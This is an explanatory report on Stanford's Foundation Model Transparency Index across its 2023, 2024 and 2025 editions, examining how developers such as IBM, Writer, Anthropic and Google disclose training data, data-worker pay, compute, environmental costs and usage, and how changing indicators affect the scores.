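# Persistent transparency gaps found by Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

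## How the index measures disclosure and which areas stayed low

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton started the index in 2023, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) houses it. A five-member board, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on its design, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the aim as progress on governance through industry standards and regulation.

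The team scores each developer on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, that each cover one kind of disclosure. A developer gets one point for each indicator whose standard it meets, so totals run from 0 to 100. The team chose the models itself in 2023. Since 2024, developers that submit their own answers have chosen which model to have scored, with guidance from the team to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society.

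The index's indicators follow the supply chain of a model. Upstream indicators cover what goes into the model, such as data, human labor and computing power. Model indicators cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. Downstream indicators cover its distribution, use and effects. The team groups related indicators within these three domains into subdomains and reports the percentage of available points companies earned in each subdomain.

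Three editions have come out, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

### What earns a point

For each indicator, the team writes a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and, since 2025, a sample answer. Two team members then independently score each company on each indicator and discuss any disagreements until they settle on one score. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 pairings of company and indicator in 2025. The agreement rate was 89.4%, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions.

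The company then sees its draft scores and can contest them or add information. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each. The average score rose by 9.71 points between the first and final scoring, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19 points.

The index awards points for disclosure, without judging whether a company's statements are true or its practices are good. Scorers compare each answer with the indicator's standard, but the procedure that Wan and colleagues describe does not include auditing answers against a company's internal records. A company that fully disclosed poor wages would score higher on that question than one that paid well but did not disclose its wages. Journalists' findings do not count because the team accepts only official company communications.

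Wan and colleagues identify six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something, because they depend on a public artifact or a visible property of the model. One is open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters. Mistral, a French developer, met that standard in 2024 with Mistral 7B but failed it in 2025 because its flagship was by then Medium 3, a closed model.

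The team also has ties to some of the companies. CRFM and its parent institute at Stanford have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the 2025 edition's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose both facts and state that the scores were final before Klyman moved and that the partnerships did not affect the scoring. The IBM partnership matters because IBM holds the highest score in the index's history, but the team publishes every company's answers, so anyone can compare IBM's with the standards.

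### Three ways of gathering the answers

For the first edition, the team searched the internet for public information on 10 developers. The mean score was 37, and Meta scored highest with 54. Such a search can miss information, and it doesn't prompt companies to publish anything new. The team therefore changed the method for the second edition, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They kept the 100 indicators and asked 19 developers to submit transparency reports addressing all of them.

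Fourteen developers agreed, and the mean score rose to 58. Much of that rise came from the reports, in which each developer gave previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the mean score. The top score, 85, went to the group behind StarCoder, an open model for writing code that Hugging Face and ServiceNow support.

In 2025 the team contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to write a report. The team considered six others too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and wrote their reports itself from public sources. The mean score for these 13 developers was 40.69, which the project's publications give as either 40 or 41. Scores ranged from 14, for Midjourney and xAI, to 95, for IBM.

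For the six reports it wrote, the team searched with an AI agent as well as by hand. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. People checked the agent's findings and decided every score. In 2023 the team had only its own search, so part of the jump in scores between the first two editions may come from information that was already public but that the team hadn't found.

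The preprint gives two different 2025 totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). Only 46 and 31 fit the published mean, since with those values the 13 scores sum to 529 and average 40.69.

### The low areas

Developers scored lowest in the upstream domain in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. In 2024 they earned 46% of the upstream points, compared with 61% of the model points and 65% of the downstream points. The 2025 averages work out to about 27%, 46% and 49%, respectively. Outside the upstream domain, companies also disclose little about who uses their models and the effects of that use.

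The table gives the average share of points that developers earned in these areas. The figures for the first two editions come from Bommasani and colleagues, and those for 2025 from Wan and colleagues. "Compute" covers the computing power used for a model, its energy use and its environmental impact. "Data labor" is human work that creates, labels or rates training data.

| Subdomain | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
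|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20% | 34% | Split into data acquisition (31%) and data properties (15%) |
| Data labor | 17% | 50% | Folded into data acquisition |
| Data access | 20% | 7% | Folded into data properties |
| Compute | 17% | 51% | 26% |
| Impact | 11% | 15% | 29% |
| Usage data | No such subdomain | No such subdomain | 25% |

For comparison, developers earned 89% of the points for describing their models' capabilities in 2024 and 69% of the points for acceptable use policies in 2025.

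A persistent gap, in this index, is an area that scored low at the start and low again at the latest count, though it may have improved in between. Compute is an example. Its score tripled in seven months and then fell by half. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed copyright status, data access, data labor and downstream impact as areas of sustained opacity, but not compute. By December 2025, compute was again among the opaque areas. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society.

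Some of the changes are also smaller than they look. The rise in data labor to 50% was due in large part to three developers that earned points by saying they used no outside data labor. Without those three, the 2024 figure is 36%. Data access had only two indicators, so its fall from 20% to 7% was a drop from four of 20 possible points in the first edition to two of 28 in the second.

Two companies account for much of the 2025 averages. IBM and Writer, a US firm that sells AI to businesses, both earned every compute point. The other 11 developers averaged 12% on compute, 22% on data acquisition, 5% on data properties, 18% on impact and 13% on usage data. Those numbers are a better guide to what an outsider can learn about a typical developer.

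### Why the 2025 figures start a new series

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For the third, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, created 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and kept only 9 unchanged.

Some of the changes made points harder to earn. Until 2024, a company could score with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think that a phrase as broad as "text generation" was uninformative, so to earn the point a company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it must now publish the code and the prompts.

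Other changes made points easier to earn. Many questions about data, products and customers now cover only the top five. For example, a developer can name its five largest sources of licensed data rather than all of them. The team was lenient about how companies determined their top five.

Since 2025, a developer can earn a point without disclosing the information if it states that it does not have it and names the party that does. For example, a company that trains its model on rented servers may depend on the cloud provider to learn how much electricity the training used. The team also generally awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about that obligation.

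Under the rule, companies are not penalized for information they cannot obtain, and the public learns where that information is held. But when a company earns a point this way, the public still does not get the figure itself. Writer earned all five points for usage data in 2025, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. They note that IBM and Writer say they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models, so the rule presumably accounts for at least one of Writer's five points.

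The stricter standards lower scores and the looser ones raise them. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect, which probably differs by area. The average impact score nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but only one of the seven impact indicators was carried over from the old list. Four of the old indicators, including those on affected market sectors and affected individuals, were not met by any developer in 2024. The new indicators cover who uses the model and through which products. The averages do not show whether companies became more open about impact or the questions became easier.

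The indicators for training data also changed. The old list had separate indicators for the data's copyright status, its licenses and the personal information in it. The 2025 list has none of these, but it has two indicators on licensed data, one about the sources and one about payment for them. Stanford CRFM's claim that training data "continues to be opaque" therefore rests on low scores in both periods, but those scores come from largely different indicators.

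Compute allows a better comparison because Wan and colleagues kept that subdomain largely as it was. It still grew from seven indicators to nine, and now has a separate question on total compute including experiments, which only IBM and Writer answered. The added indicators must explain some of the fall from 51% to 26%, but some of it reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI, for example, named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

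Much of the 17-point drop in the mean also reflects a change in the set of companies. The nine developers scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from an average of about 55 to about 49. The four newcomers averaged under 22, and several 2024 participants, including that year's top scorer, were no longer included. The decline among the nine would have been larger without IBM, which rose by 31 points. Seven of the nine scored lower than before, and the average for the eight other than IBM fell from about 54 to about 44.

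The six developers that the team has scored in every edition (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged about 36, then 54, then 43. Their average rose and then partly fell, as the scores in the compute row did. These averages cover the same companies each time, but the questions did not stay the same across editions.

The cleanest test of whether disclosure declined would compare the same companies on the nine indicators that never changed. Wan and colleagues examine those answers but report only examples, not an average. The examples are still the firmest evidence of decline in the 2025 edition, because they show companies no longer disclosing facts they once published, regardless of how the index is scored. AI21 Labs, which ranks third overall, gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

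## Training data, copyright and the pay of data workers

In the first two editions, the team asked ten questions about training data, two about outside access to it, and seven about the people who create and label it. Six of the ten data questions cover the data and its preparation: its size, its sources, how the developer selected them, how it curated the data, whether it augmented the data, and how it filtered out harmful material. The other four cover the people with a stake in the data: who created it, whether it is copyrighted, under what license the developer uses it, and whether it contains personal information.

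No developer earned any of those four points in 2023. Stanford CRFM reported that Hugging Face received the top data score that year, 60%, for BLOOMZ, a model from the open research collaboration BigScience. Hugging Face must therefore have earned the other six points. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Inflection earned none of the ten.

The standards were fairly modest. For sources, a developer had to name websites, datasets or suppliers, and "the internet" did not count. For creators, it had to give some description of the people behind the data, such as the languages they speak or where they live. For copyright and license, it had to give the status for some meaningful breakdown of the data, but not for every document. A developer could earn the copyright or personal information point by saying that its data contained copyrighted material or personal information.

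IBM missed the copyright and license points in 2024 even though it had described its training datasets individually in its technical report and disclosed how it filtered for copyright. The scorers still couldn't tell which data was copyrighted or licensed, according to their notes in Stanford CRFM's *IBM*. The group behind StarCoder was the only developer to score on any of the four questions that year. Its job was easier than most because StarCoder's training data is largely source code, and public code repositories often state a license, while web pages rarely do.

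### How the 2025 questions differ

In 2025 the team reorganized the data questions around the ways a company can acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data, or paying people to write it. Wan and colleagues say they aligned the indicators with a template that the EU's AI Office had prepared for public summaries of training data. Several older questions have no direct equivalent in the new version.

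| Topic | Question in 2023 and 2024 | Closest question in 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of the data sources | Top five public datasets; top five licensed sources | Only IBM named licensed sources |
| Creators | Some description of the people who created the data | Top five sources of new human-made data | AI21 Labs and IBM among those that met it |
| Copyright status | Status for some breakdown of the data | None | Not scored |
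| License | License status for some breakdown of the data | Licensed sources, and payment for them | Only IBM met both |
| Personal information | Whether the data contains it | None | Not scored |
| Outside access | Two questions: can outsiders query the data, and can they get it directly? | Does at least one independent party have access? | Only IBM met it |

The questions on licensed data cover suppliers that have a contract with the developer. But almost all models are also trained on publicly available data, much of it crawled from websites whose owners have no such contract. The 2025 indicators do not cover how much of that material is under copyright.

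The nearest question is about crawling. To earn the point, a company must name its web crawler and explain how site owners can opt out. Anthropic, Google and IBM did so. AI21 Labs earned the point by answering that it does no crawling itself and that, when it uses existing web collections, it excludes sites whose robots.txt files indicate copyrighted or personal material. Site owners use robots.txt files to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The files don't record who owns the copyright, so this filter can leave in plenty of copyrighted text.

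The claim that copyright status was still opaque in 2025 is partly an inference, because the index team did not ask about it that year. No developer disclosed it in 2023, and one did in 2024. The inference is reasonable, since outsiders can hardly work out the copyright status of datasets that a company won't name. But it rests on answers to related questions, and a company that had begun to publish the copyright status of its data would not have scored any higher for it in 2025.

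### What companies say about licensed data

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists four licensed sources for IBM: OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, the engineering association IEEE, and Scale. No other company named any licensed sources, although news outlets have reported widely on licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

IBM also earned the point for payment. It said that it pays three of the suppliers "a license fee" and that its contract with Webhose forbids it to discuss payment. So even IBM has not disclosed how much it pays for data.

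AI21 Labs said its contracts prohibit it from naming its data suppliers or disclosing what it pays them. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records a zero for the sources and a point for the payment, because the scorers accept a contractual ban as an answer only to the question about payment. Anthropic called the same information proprietary and got zero on both. The scorers explained that Anthropic had not cited a specific contract, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic added that naming licensed sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Despite AI21's point, the public knows no more about what it pays for data than about what Anthropic pays.

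### Size, composition and access

The data properties subdomain has five indicators: the size of the data, its languages, its subject areas, outside access, and whether someone else could reassemble it. Together, the 13 companies earned 10 of the 65 available points. IBM earned five, Writer earned two (for size and languages), and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one (for size). The other eight earned none.

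The disclosures that earned points vary in how much they reveal. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer put its text data at about 4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and broke it down by language using a publicly available tool. IBM gave a total of 12 trillion tokens and estimated that 40% of its documents were about finance and business. But IBM calculated its percentages before it sampled documents for the final training mixture, so the model may have been trained on quite different proportions.

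IBM named Schellman, which audited it for a certification, and its own subsidiary Red Hat as the outside parties with access to its training data. The standard requires one party that is financially independent of the developer, so Schellman was enough. An auditor's access is useful, but researchers still can't search the data for their own work or for copyrighted books. In 2023, by contrast, Hugging Face and Stability AI had released their data along with their models.

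It can be hard to tell whether a company stopped disclosing something on purpose, as in the case of AI21 Labs. In 2024 it disclosed for the index that the corpus for its model Jurassic-2 was 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024). In 2025, when asked about the data size for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, it gave the model's number of parameters instead. Wan and colleagues list this as a regression. The public did lose information, but the answer reads more like a mix-up than a refusal. However, AI21 Labs corrected many of its draft answers, and the data size was still missing at the end.

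AI21 Labs also reported that its text was 80% English and 20% unknown. The scorers gave no point for this because the company described its classifier only as internal. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the company disclosed nothing about its data's properties, which is slightly too harsh.

### The seven labor questions

In 2023 and 2024, the team asked developers whether they used data labor, who employed the workers, where the workers were, what they earned, what instructions and protections they received, and which outside firms were involved.

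The ten developers in the first edition earned 12 of 70 possible points, or 17%. Hugging Face earned six, Meta and Anthropic two each, OpenAI and Stability AI one each, and the other five none. Only Hugging Face and Anthropic scored on wages.

In 2024, the 14 developers earned 49 of 98 points on data labor. Three of them reported no outside data labor, and the other 11 earned 28 of 77 points. The three therefore earned all 21 remaining points, so they must have received full marks for having no such workers to report on.

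Scoring the three developers this way is defensible, because a company that uses no data workers has answered the question completely. But it makes the average a poor guide to how much the public knows about the workers other companies use. Without the three, the 33-point rise shrinks to 19 points, which is still a considerable improvement. Stability AI, for example, disclosed that it used outside labor and what it paid.

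### One point for pay, location and protections

For the 2025 edition, the team merged pay, location and protections into one indicator, called data laborer practices. To earn the point, a company must give the pay in dollars or local currency, name any country where at least a quarter of the workers are located, and describe any labor protections. The sample answer describes workers in Kenya who earn 15,000 shillings a month. A company also earns the point if it says it is not aware of its data workers' conditions.

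AI21 Labs, Writer and IBM all earned the point, and their answers have almost nothing in common.

AI21 Labs gave specific pay figures for its annotation team, which is in Israel and earns between $60,000 and $150,000, depending on the role. These are salaried technology employees, unlike the contract workers in poorer countries whose treatment made data labor a human rights issue. The scorers accepted the company's answer, which mentions benefits but no specific protections. The answer also leaves out the staff of outside organizations, which help filter the company's data according to another of its answers.

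Writer described its annotators' work in some detail, but in its next answer said that it was "not aware" of the labor practices of the third parties whose employees produced its data. Some annotators ranked the model's outputs using a structured rubric and received "detailed onboarding and iterative feedback". Others labeled medical records or summarized earnings reports. Writer knew enough about these people to train them and correct their work, but not what they earned. The index gave Writer a point for each of the two answers.

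IBM answered that it had acquired no new human-generated data, so the question did not apply. The indicator covers only data that a company acquires specifically to build its model and excludes the labor behind existing data that the company licenses. IBM's licensed sources include Scale, presumably Scale AI, the data-labeling firm that the team uses as an example of a source of human-generated data. People may well have produced the data IBM licensed from Scale, but IBM did not have to disclose anything about them to get full marks.

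Anthropic and Google did not earn the point. Anthropic published wellbeing standards for its crowd-work vendors and said it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gave no amounts. Google cited guidelines under which companies should pay data workers more than the local living wage. It did not tell the team what the workers on its flagship model earned or where they were, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points on any data acquisition indicator, including this one.

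Before the merger, a company that disclosed its protections but not its wages could get credit for the protections. Now Anthropic gets zero while Writer gets a point, although Anthropic has told the public far more about its workers' conditions. The scores also no longer show how many companies disclose wages. Of the five companies whose answers appear above, only AI21 Labs disclosed them.

Anthropic lost the wage point it earned in 2023, but it may not have removed any information. In 2025, the scorers did not count worker instructions from Anthropic's earlier research papers because it was unclear whether the company still used them. They would presumably have rejected old wage figures for the same reason. The public still has less current information about wages than it had in 2023.

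### What the law now requires

Two laws now require some of the disclosures that companies declined to make voluntarily. Under the EU's AI Act, every developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and, according to Wan and colleagues, penalties begin on August 2, 2026. It also applies to companies, such as Meta, that have not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

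The 2025 edition could not measure the effect of this rule. The companies' flagship models dated from May 2025 or earlier, and the Act as passed in 2024 gives developers of models already on the market when the obligation began until August 2027 to comply. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise data scores from the 2026 edition onward.

The rise in scores will depend on the template, which requires less detail than the index in several places. A developer must list the most heavily crawled web domains, which would be new information from most companies. For licensed data, however, it only has to state whether it has licensing agreements and for what kinds of content, without naming the suppliers. It can also report the size of its data in very wide ranges.

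The summary that Google (2026) published for its Gemini models, for example, has three options for the amount of audio: less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. The index requires data size to one significant figure, so a range would not earn the point. Google describes the audio as recorded and digitized sound, "including speech recordings and sound effects", which would fit nearly any collection of audio. Google did give a knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, January 2025.

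California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and a general range for the number of data points. Developers must also state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. The index dropped similar questions in 2025. The law requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own. A developer could plausibly comply by stating that its data includes some copyrighted works, which wouldn't tell a novelist whether her books were included.

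Neither law requires developers to disclose what they pay their data workers. For wages, the public still depends on what companies choose to publish.

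## Compute, environmental cost, usage and societal impact

Training a model takes computing power, which uses electricity and water and costs money. In the first two editions, seven indicators covered compute: the number of arithmetic operations in training, how long training took, what chips the developer used, who owned them, how much energy they consumed, how much carbon that emitted, and any broader environmental effects. The 2025 list has indicators for water use, how the developer divides its computing power among teams, and, separately, the number of operations including experiments. The total cost of building the model has its own indicator outside the compute subdomain.

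Most of these indicators require a number, but only to one significant figure, and the developer may estimate it.

### Who disclosed compute

Much of the rise in compute scores in 2024 came from figures that companies had not published before. According to Bommasani and colleagues, six companies gave new information about the number of operations, four about energy use and two about carbon emissions.

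The companies with the best-known models contributed little to this rise. Of the eight developers in both editions, AI21 Labs and the group around Hugging Face each gained six of the seven points, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI gained none. Hugging Face's gain partly reflects its switch from BLOOMZ to StarCoder.

In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training Jurassic-2 took 6 × 10²³ operations, used 570 to 760 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and emitted 200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide. Those figures are still public, but Wan and colleagues point out that in 2025 the company did not report compute, electricity use or emissions for its new flagship model, Jamba 1.6.

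IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 compute points awarded in 2025. Seven of the other 12 were for naming the compute provider, which a company like Google or Meta can do just by saying that it uses its own data centers. DeepSeek also disclosed its hardware, the length of its final training run and its internal allocation of compute. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned no compute points. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about the models that probably took the most compute to train, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

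Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training. IBM and Writer gave figures for energy, carbon and water. Meta gave only carbon figures for Llama 4. It reported 1,999 tons of CO2-equivalent based on the average emissions of the local power grids, and zero under an accounting method that credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. Meta did not earn the point for energy use, but outsiders can estimate it roughly from the carbon figure. At the US average of 0.39 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 1,999 tons corresponds to about 5,100 MWh.

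### What IBM and Writer reported

In the reports published by Stanford CRFM, IBM's answers are mostly about Granite 3.0 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and Writer's answers are about Palmyra X5. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| | IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | Writer, Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, final run | 5.66 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations, with experiments | 5.3 × 10²⁴ (all Granite 3.0 models) | 3 × 10²⁵ |
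| Chips | 768 Nvidia H100s | 512 Nvidia H100s |
| Duration | 120 days; 832,102 GPU-hours | 4 weeks; 340,000 GPU-hours |
| Energy | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 295 tons | 55 tons |
| Water | 2.1 million liters | 0.03 million liters |
| Cost | $10 million | $7–8 million |

IBM and Writer both reported estimates of training energy rather than measurements, and they made different assumptions. IBM multiplied its GPU-hours by 700 watts per chip and added 30% for cooling and other overhead. Writer assumed about 400 watts per chip, including overhead. By these estimates, Writer used less than a fifth of the energy that IBM did, for twice as many operations. Under IBM's assumptions, Writer's training run would have used about 310 MWh, more than twice what Writer reported.

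The water figures differ even more. IBM used a measurement from its own data center, 2.83 liters per kilowatt-hour. Writer took 0.2 liters from the research literature and called the result a lower bound. Both companies met the standard because they explained their methods, but readers can't tell from the figures which company trained more efficiently.

The energy, carbon and water figures also cover only the final training run. At the company Writer, experiments and other development work brought total computing operations to 25 times those of the final run. IBM reported 7.7 million GPU-hours for the whole Granite 3.0 family, or about 7,000 MWh at the power per chip IBM assumed. That is roughly nine times the energy it reported for the 8B model's final run, though the experiments served several models.

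IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to develop. IBM reported spending $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pre-training run, and later training and its related experiments. It calculated these costs from GPU-hours at an assumed market price of $2.25 per hour, so they appear to leave out salaries and data licenses. The index's sample answer includes staff and data acquisition costs.

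Writer reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret this as 80% for the final run and 20% for research computing. This is hard to reconcile with Writer's operation counts, in which the final run accounts for only 4% of the total. The $6 million may also cover the experiments, but Writer's answer doesn't give enough detail to tell.

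### Checking the numbers

When a company publishes several related figures, outsiders can check them against each other. Writer, for example, said in its 2024 disclosure that it had trained its Palmyra-X model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 GPU-hours. It also reported 8.2 × 10²³ operations, 812 MWh of energy and 207 tons of CO2-equivalent emissions. Bommasani and colleagues list these figures, but the following calculation is not theirs.

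Writer probably reported half the true number of GPU-hours. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days gives about 1.82 million GPU-hours, twice the 910,000 Writer stated. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. To reach the operation count in 910,000 GPU-hours, Writer's chips would have had to run at about 80% of that peak, compared with about 40% for 1.82 million GPU-hours. The lower rate is much more typical of large training runs, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

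The energy figure could fit either chip count. It works out to about 450 watts per chip on the higher count and 890 watts on the lower one. An A100 draws up to 400 watts by itself, so 450 watts is plausible for a chip and its cooling, and 890 watts is possible if Writer also counted the rest of the server.

In Writer's 2025 figures, the GPU-hours match the number of chips and weeks but look too low for the reported number of operations. H100 chips would have to run at about 99% of their 16-bit peak to perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 340,000 GPU-hours. Writer says in one answer that some of the chips were older A100s, which would push the required rate above 100%. Unless Writer trained in faster 8-bit arithmetic, which its compute answers don't mention, at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

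IBM's operation count is more consistent with its other figures. A common rule of thumb, which Writer also used, is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For 8 billion parameters and the 12 trillion tokens IBM reported, this gives 5.8 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of IBM's figure. The duration is less clear, because IBM's 768 chips could have supplied 832,102 GPU-hours in about 45 days, but IBM says training took 120. Training may have paused, or used fewer chips for part of the time.

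Neither company lost a compute point in 2025 over these discrepancies, because the scorers do not audit the answers. Both companies did publish enough for others to find the problems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing comparable for o3 and Claude 4, which earned no compute points.

### Who uses the models

The index has also found persistently low transparency about what happens after models are released. The four impact indicators that no developer met in 2024 were affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports and geographic statistics. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the public had little to no information about who used foundation models, where, and for what.

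The 2025 edition has five indicators for usage data. They cover the channels through which the developer can see usage, the number of queries each channel handles per month, what people use the model for, where those people are, and how the developer retains and deletes data. Seven impact indicators cover the products that use the model, their monthly users, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business and government customers, and any measured benefits.

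IBM and Writer earned nine of the 16 points that all 13 companies earned for usage data, without having to give any usage statistics. Seven of the nine came under the rule for information a company does not hold. IBM earned three of those seven by saying that it had no access to outside usage data, even for watsonx.ai, a platform it owns and operates, because its terms of service forbid such access. The other two points were for IBM's data retention policy and Writer's statement that its model retains no user data.

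IBM explained why it lacked the data. Writer answered only "Not disclosed" about its channels, and "No disclosure to company" about volume, types of use and geography, presumably meaning that its customers do not share the information. The scorers gave each of these answers a point, with the note "Company acknowledges no disclosure". They wrote the same note when Writer refused to publish its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, but gave that answer no points.

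There is also reason to doubt that Writer had nothing to report. In its impact answers, it said its platform had about 40,000 monthly active users, with about 75% of usage coming from businesses, and mentioned having "broad use case data and usage analytics". Its perfect score for usage data therefore seems too generous, even under the index's own rule.

IBM said it could not name its five largest business users because it had no usage data. The index's scorers replied that it could rank them by revenue, and withheld the point. Writer earned that point even though it named no customers and only described its top ones in terms such as "a global beauty brand" and "a global insurance company".

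IBM and Writer each earned six of the seven points for impact. Writer's answers included figures, as did some of IBM's. IBM named seven of its products that use Granite and reported that the US Open tennis tournament had used the models to increase its output of match reports by 220%. For the benefits point, Writer cited its own test, in which an AI agent cut the time to compare five software products by about 90%. Such figures resemble customer testimonials more than studies of social impact.

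None of the seven impact indicators is about harm. The index covers security and misuse incidents in a separate subdomain, which mainly concerns how a company handles reports. A company could earn full marks for impact without disclosing whether its model had harmed anyone.

### Why energy figures need usage figures

A model's total energy use is roughly the energy needed to build it plus the energy per user exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges. Wan and colleagues note that some companies now publish the environmental impact of an average exchange. This figure excludes training, and readers can't calculate the total impact of use from it without knowing the number of exchanges.

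If each reply takes 0.3 watt-hours, a model that produces a million replies a day would use about 110 MWh a year, far less than IBM's 757 MWh for one training run. At a billion replies a day, it would use about 110,000 MWh a year, and a training run on IBM's scale would add less than 1% to that.

The 2025 index includes an indicator for monthly queries, reported to one significant figure, which would be precise enough for this sort of estimate. But even IBM and Writer, which disclosed their training energy, gave no query counts. Most of the other companies disclosed neither.

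### Reporting outside the index

Some companies publish useful research on how people use their models without disclosing total usage. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area. The company has released findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks that people do with its Claude models. Such research can show which uses are common, but not how many people use a model for a given task unless the company also discloses total usage.

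The index misses some disclosures. For example, it has no indicator for models' effects on users' mental health, though Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI says considerably more about these effects than Anthropic does.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 organizations documented the impacts of their models. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. The report rated the progress that the leading organizations and the rest of the field had made on four practices between 2025 and 2026, rather than scoring disclosures on a 100-point scale.

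| Practice | Leading organizations | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on societal impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings because the published summary gives "Limited" in one table and "Moderate" in another. Under either rating, the leaders did better on usage information than on anything else. The index's low average for usage data is consistent with this, since a few of the 13 companies can publish a lot without raising the average much.

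Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about AI usage and its possible effects on the labor market. Companies have warned of risks to entry-level workers and changes in the skills jobs require. But they have not published research on the abuse of workers or how they source labor, which fits the index's findings on data workers.

Much less is known about harm. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate with AI, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some companies voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also prioritize security risks over wider safety concerns when collecting feedback.

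Partnership on AI also found that companies report environmental impacts in different ways, and it called standards crucial. For example, IBM and Writer based their water estimates on assumptions per kilowatt-hour that differ by a factor of 14.

Usage may be easier to report, at least for companies that run their own services. Partnership on AI concluded that these companies can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Tracking is harder for developers of open-weight models because other people run the models on their own machines. IBM, for instance, knows that people have downloaded Granite millions of times but says it has no country-level download figures.

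## Explanations for the gaps and how well they fit the scores

IBM says it lacks download figures by country, whereas OpenAI presumably knows whose computers it trains on but no longer discloses it. Bommasani and colleagues found both kinds of gap when they discussed the 2024 answers with companies. Some companies had the information and chose to withhold it, while others lacked it or would have found it costly to compile.

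Companies that withheld information cited legal exposure over matters such as training data, and trade secrets such as details of the model. Internal coordination was a major obstacle for companies that lacked the information. At a large company, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to weigh in before a release. In a few cases another party had the information, such as a cloud provider that measures electricity use or a customer that deploys the model.

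Stanford CRFM also suggested in 2023 that some companies had not disclosed certain things because they had never considered whether to. If so, asking them directly should help, and in 2024 every developer that submitted a report published something new. But this explains the remaining gaps poorly, because some companies have clearly considered whether to disclose more. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Anthropic acknowledged that they do not disclose information for 33, 30 and 27 indicators, respectively.

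### The reasons companies give

Anthropic said that the information for all 27 indicators is proprietary and that the company withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons, according to Wan and colleagues. It said that details about its training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. It also said that details of compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. On environmental impact, Google pointed to the lack of industry-standard reporting methods, and it said that some downstream effects are complex to measure.

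The risk of poisoning could justify hiding the names of websites, but it is a weaker reason to hide the total size of the data, which Google also did not disclose.

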